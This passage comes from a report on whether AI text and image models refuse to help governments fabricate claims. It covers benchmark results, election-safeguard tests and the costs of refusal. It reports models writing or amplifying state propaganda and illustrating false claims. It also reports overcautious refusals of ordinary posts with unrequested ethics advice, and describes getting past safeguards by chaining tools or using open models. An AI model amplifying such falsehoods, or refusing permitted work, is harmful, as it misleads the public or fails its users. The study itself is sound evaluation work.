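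OpenAI also limits how far it applies the argument. The same principles prohibit using its technology to retaliate against people for exercising their rights or to fabricate evidence. But both prohibitions appear under the heading of mass domestic surveillance, and they might not cover a picture that a press office posts on X and never submits to a court.

A government can escape all of these rules by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Some of these models come with conditions. For example, the licence that xAI (2025) attached to its downloadable Grok 2 model links to the company's acceptable use policy. But the developer cannot see how the files are used, and there is no account to suspend. After OpenAI cut off the developer of the Dean Phillips chatbot, the group behind it reportedly planned to try again with open-source software.

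Even people with a strong reason to leave hosted services sometimes keep using them. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that China's online influence strategy emphasised Chinese open-weight models run locally. The operators it banned in June used ChatGPT anyway, through VPNs, and gave it their internal reports to edit. OpenAI could not explain the choice. They may have found ChatGPT more convenient, and a press officer who wants a picture online within half an hour of an arrest would have the same reason to use whichever tool is already open.

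## Whether AI models refuse to make official fabrications

An AI model can enforce its developer's rules before anyone sees a fabrication, by refusing to make it. In tests from 2025 and 2026, chatbots varied widely in whether they would write posts promoting claims from state-backed media. Image and video generators illustrated most of the false claims testers gave them.

### What a model can tell from a request

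Suppose someone uploads a portrait of a transport minister and a photograph of a flooded street, and types, "Put the minister in the street in rubber boots, talking to residents. Make it look like a news photo." A satirist might want the picture to mock a minister who is widely known to have spent the flood at a ski resort. A news illustrator might print "fake" across it and use it in an article on how easily politicians can fake a visit. The minister's press office might want to post it as if it recorded a real visit.

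The model receives the same words and files in all three cases. These usually don't identify the requester, because a press officer may have an ordinary account. A web search may not establish whether the visit happened, since it finds little about a street that no reporter has reached. The input also never includes the caption, which could determine whether the same picture is used as a joke or a lie.

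Asking users about their purpose helps only if they answer honestly. White House officials called the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong a meme after publishing it, and a press officer could tell a chatbot the same thing beforehand. Other requests would raise no suspicion because they resemble ones architects often make, such as for pictures of restored columns. In October 2026, Trump posted a before-and-after comparison of a White House column, which Google's detection tool flagged as made or edited with OpenAI, according to gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026).

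### Writing posts for state-backed claims

The most detailed evidence on whether models help governments mislead people is about text. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) monitors about a million items a week from sources linked to Russia, China and Iran. These include state media, covert news sites and the accounts of officials and diplomats, so some of the claims probably come from official accounts.

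Software extracts individual claims from these items and removes duplicates. One AI model rates how much harm each claim would do if it were false and widely believed. Another checks the claim against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. The researchers keep the claims rated most harmful, drop those the check found to be true, and sample 50 new ones each week.

The July 2026 results cover 17 models from eight providers. Each model receives every claim in four framings, ranging from a plain request for a social media post to a role in which promoting the claim would seem normal. The framings never mention disinformation or the claim's origin, so the results cannot show whether a model would act differently if it knew a ministry was asking.

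A separate model from the French company Mistral classifies each response by whether it contains a usable post, and whether the post softens the claim, repeats it or makes it more harmful. It matched human raters 92.3% of the time on the main verdict and 84.6% of the time on severity. The integrity score is the share of responses that neither repeated the claim nor made it more harmful. The table shows seven of the models, with results from two control tests in the last two columns.

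| Model | Integrity score | Made the claim more harmful | Wrote posts on harmless facts | Wrote posts on accurate criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 1.1% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.8% | 0.5% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7% | 0.7% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 0.0% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36.2% | 1.5% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.4% | 4.2% | 96% | 18% |
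| Ministral 14B | 9.3% | 62.2% | 96% | 98% |

Mistral's three Ministral models made the claim worse in 62% to 67% of their responses. In an earlier run, for example, Ministral 8B added an accusation about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons". The judge does not seem to have favoured its own family of models. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but softened 35% of the claims and never made one worse.

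The provider mattered more than the model's size. Mistral's smallest model scored about as badly as one nearly five times larger. Newer models did not always perform better. Claude Opus 5 spread the claim in 13% of responses, compared with about 3% for its predecessor. The plain request worked best across the models, so an operator would gain little from inventing a cover story.

A model can get a high integrity score by avoiding politics. To check for this, the researchers asked for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest integrity score, wrote acceptable posts for only 70% of them. It often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judge counted as softening the claim. OpenAI's models wrote 95% to 97% of the harmless posts but also spread many more of the state-backed claims.

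The second control test used 50 accurate statements that the Chinese government dislikes, such as the statement that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 18% of these, compared with 67% of the state-backed claims. Kimi K3's provider blocked 55 of 200 such requests before they reached the model. But another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, wrote 92% of the posts. A model that avoids whatever embarrasses a government offers poor protection against that government's fabrications, because it may refuse requests from critics more often than requests from officials.

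The benchmark tests whether models will write English text and includes no images. It covers three authoritarian states and campaigns aimed at foreign audiences, so it leaves out most of what a government tells its own citizens and everything the White House or a European ministry publishes. Some of the claims are predictions or slanted opinions that nobody can prove false, so a model that helps promote them may be assisting a campaign without stating a falsehood.

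### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports a test with 600 prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one.

The test rightly includes legitimate requests, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything. But two models got almost every answer right, so the test is too easy to show how they would handle harder cases.

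The models did worse in longer conversations. When Anthropic simulated users working step by step towards an influence operation, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. A 6% failure rate is low for one conversation, but a determined user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 46% (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Anthropic also monitors the models it releases, which might catch someone who keeps trying.

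Anthropic also tested for the first time whether models could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged the models would still need substantial human direction.

Anthropic defines influence operations by their fake personas, fabricated content and deceptive amplification. A press office that posts one false picture under its own name needs only the fabricated content, so good results on influence-operation tests may not carry over to this case.

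### Pictures of things that did not happen

A company whose chatbot rejects a false claim may still sell a tool that illustrates it. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, gave six chatbots false claims about elections, and all six consistently declined to endorse them. But every image, video and audio tool it tested produced convincing fakes, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). One fake showed an invented raid on a voter registration drive. A government might publish a picture like this to frighten people away from voting.

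*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that when the Brennan Center repeated its tests on six image generators in October, only OpenAI showed real improvement. Its ChatGPT now answered requests for pictures of election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI had become more permissive and produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

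*False Claims, Credible Images* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test that covers subjects beyond elections. The researchers collected 1,000 false claims on ten subjects, including government decisions and military operations. They asked four commercial image models to present each claim as ten kinds of evidence, such as a newspaper page, an official document or a documentary photograph. An AI judge scored how fully each picture conveyed the claim, and only the top score counted as a success.

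| Image model | Fully conveyed the claim, all formats | Fully conveyed it as a documentary photograph | Recognised the claim as false when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 55.8% | 17.5% | 100% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash (ByteDance) | 73.2% | 23.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 77.0% | 23.9% | 100% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 (xAI) | 89.4% | 74.6% | 58.4% |

The photographs matter most for official fabrications, because a ministry doesn't need AI to produce false documents on its own letterhead. Ye and colleagues take the low rates for photographs as a sign of stronger safeguards. A less reassuring explanation is that a photograph contains few words and often can't express a whole claim. The three models with low rates still averaged about 4 out of 5 for how well their photographs conveyed the claims, so they often produced something close to what the researchers requested.

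When asked directly, the models from OpenAI and Google identified every claim as false, but they still illustrated most of them. Making a model check the claim before it draws therefore seems an easy improvement. When the researchers did this, 93% of attempts to produce the images failed with Google's model, 76% with OpenAI's, 68% with ByteDance's and 36% with xAI's.

This kind of check works best on claims that reliable sources have already refuted, which is why the researchers chose such claims. But officials can fabricate a picture of an event before anyone else has reported on it. The White House posted its altered photo, which showed Levy Armstrong weeping, about half an hour after the original appeared. A model trying to verify her expression would have had only one photograph as evidence.

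Smaller tests also found few refusals. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) describes an October 2025 test in which the company's Sora 2 model produced realistic videos for 16 of 20 false claims. Their employer, NewsGuard, later gave Google's Nano Banana Pro 30 false claims and got an image for every one on the first attempt. *Fake Image Factories*, a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that popular image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. These tests used different prompts, so they do not prove that the tools have become less cautious, but they give no sign that the tools have become more cautious.

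In October 2026, OpenAI's new image generator produced false images of midterm candidates 80% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). This seems to conflict with the improvement that the Brennan Center found in the same month. The results probably differ because OpenAI's new safeguard covers pictures of election interference, and an insulting picture of a candidate may not count as interference. A picture of a weeping defendant or a burning oil terminal has even less to do with voting, so the safeguard may not cover it either.

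### Tests with the arrest photograph

Reporters have tried the same edit that the White House published, which added tears to Levy Armstrong's face. Particle.news' *White House Defends AI-Altered Photo of Activist, Raising Misinformation and Accountability Fears* summarises a January 2026 report by Gizmodo, in which Gemini and ChatGPT would make the edit while Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused. ChatGPT complied even though OpenAI's rule on likenesses already seemed to forbid the edit.

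The comparison covers four tools and one picture, and the summary does not include how many times Gizmodo tried each tool. Claude's refusal is weaker evidence than Copilot's, because Claude might not have been able to make a convincing edit anyway. The Gemini result is firmer because reporters at a second outlet also got it to make the edit, according to The New York Times' *White House Posts Photo Altered to Show Arrested Minnesota Protester Crying* (2026).

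A single attempt can easily give readers the wrong idea of how reliable a safeguard is. In October 2026, Pearl asked ChatGPT for a realistic image of someone throwing away ballots outside a polling place (*ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*). ChatGPT produced a cartoon, then a photorealistic version when Pearl asked for one. But it refused a CNET reporter's similar follow-up request about immigration agents at a polling place.

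### What refusal costs

Models also refuse people who have good reasons to ask. The results from *InfoOps Bench* give a rough idea of how much this affects requests for text. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for political posts, 100 from propagandists and 900 from ordinary users.

| Model | Propaganda posts written | Ordinary posts refused or spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 100 | 270 of 900 |
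| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 of 100 | 45 of 900 |

Haiku's caution prevents 35 more propaganda posts but causes 225 failures on ordinary ones. This may be worthwhile if the propaganda could start a riot, but not if it would have reached only a few dozen people. Many of these failures were mild, because a user can delete an added paragraph of advice.

If every image model refused to depict officials in invented scenes, satirists would probably lose the most. A government could hire a studio instead, while a satirist may have only a free chatbot. The refusals would therefore make satire harder while only slightly hindering deception by the powerful. They would also hinder journalism, since The New York Times could show how easily anyone could alter the arrest photograph only because Gemini and Grok did what its reporters asked.

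Governments also use invented scenes in ordinary work, such as a planning office's picture of a bridge it has not built. An AI model that refused to make such scenes would protect nobody, because viewers know they are imaginary.

Refusing some requests inconveniences far fewer legitimate users than refusing others. Few people have a legitimate need for a realistic picture of a real, identifiable woman crying as an officer leads her away, but film-makers, game designers and news graphics departments all have uses for a picture of a burning oil terminal.

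OpenAI's cartoons are a sensible compromise between refusing and complying. Josh Lawson, the company's head of elections, told CNET that the aim was to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image" while leaving people free to make social commentary. In the flooded-street example, the satirist could still make the joke with a cartoon minister, but the press office could not pass the image off as a photograph. The illustrator would lose more, because an article about convincing fakes needs a convincing example. Gemini refused Pearl's request about the ballots, which would have stopped a satirist as well as a fraudster.

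### When another tool will comply

When one AI tool refuses a request, a user can try another. The Brennan Center asked a tool from the video company Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, and it produced the scene with ordinary letters instead. The testers then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots at their request. Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal may sometimes be better than a partial one, because a partial refusal gives the user a nearly finished fake.

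The results for documentary photographs show how much one permissive tool matters. Google's, OpenAI's and ByteDance's models each fell short at least 76% of the time, while xAI's fell short about 25% of the time. If the four models failed independently, all of them would fail on the same claim about 12% of the time (0.825 × 0.761 × 0.770 × 0.254). Without xAI's model, the figure would be 48%. The models probably tend to fail on the same claims, so all four would fail together more than 12% of the time, but the most permissive model would still largely determine what a persistent user can get.

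Open models are even less of an obstacle. *CivicBench* (2026) tested eight open video models on 1,350 descriptions of political scenes, such as speeches, press briefings and protests, and every model produced a video for every description. The politicians were invented and the scenes contained no violence, so there was little reason for a refusal. But people can run open models like these on a single consumer graphics card, and no company can add refusals to those copies later.

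Refusals by the best-known tools still stop people who are in a hurry or don't care enough to try again, and official posts often depend on speed. A junior press officer who gets a refusal also has to choose a second tool deliberately, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that the picture was a thoughtless joke. A developer may also reasonably decline to take part in a deception even if a competitor will.

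However, refusal can push users towards tools that leave no trace. In December 2026, *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?* (Novak, 2026) reported that viral pictures of Trump kissing a woman on a golf course contained an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's safeguards had not prevented the pictures, but the watermark showed that they were AI-generated. If ChatGPT had refused, their maker might have given up, or might have used an open model that left no watermark for investigators to find. For ambiguous requests, such as the burning oil terminal, a developer may therefore do more good by letting its model make the picture with a durable watermark than by having it refuse.
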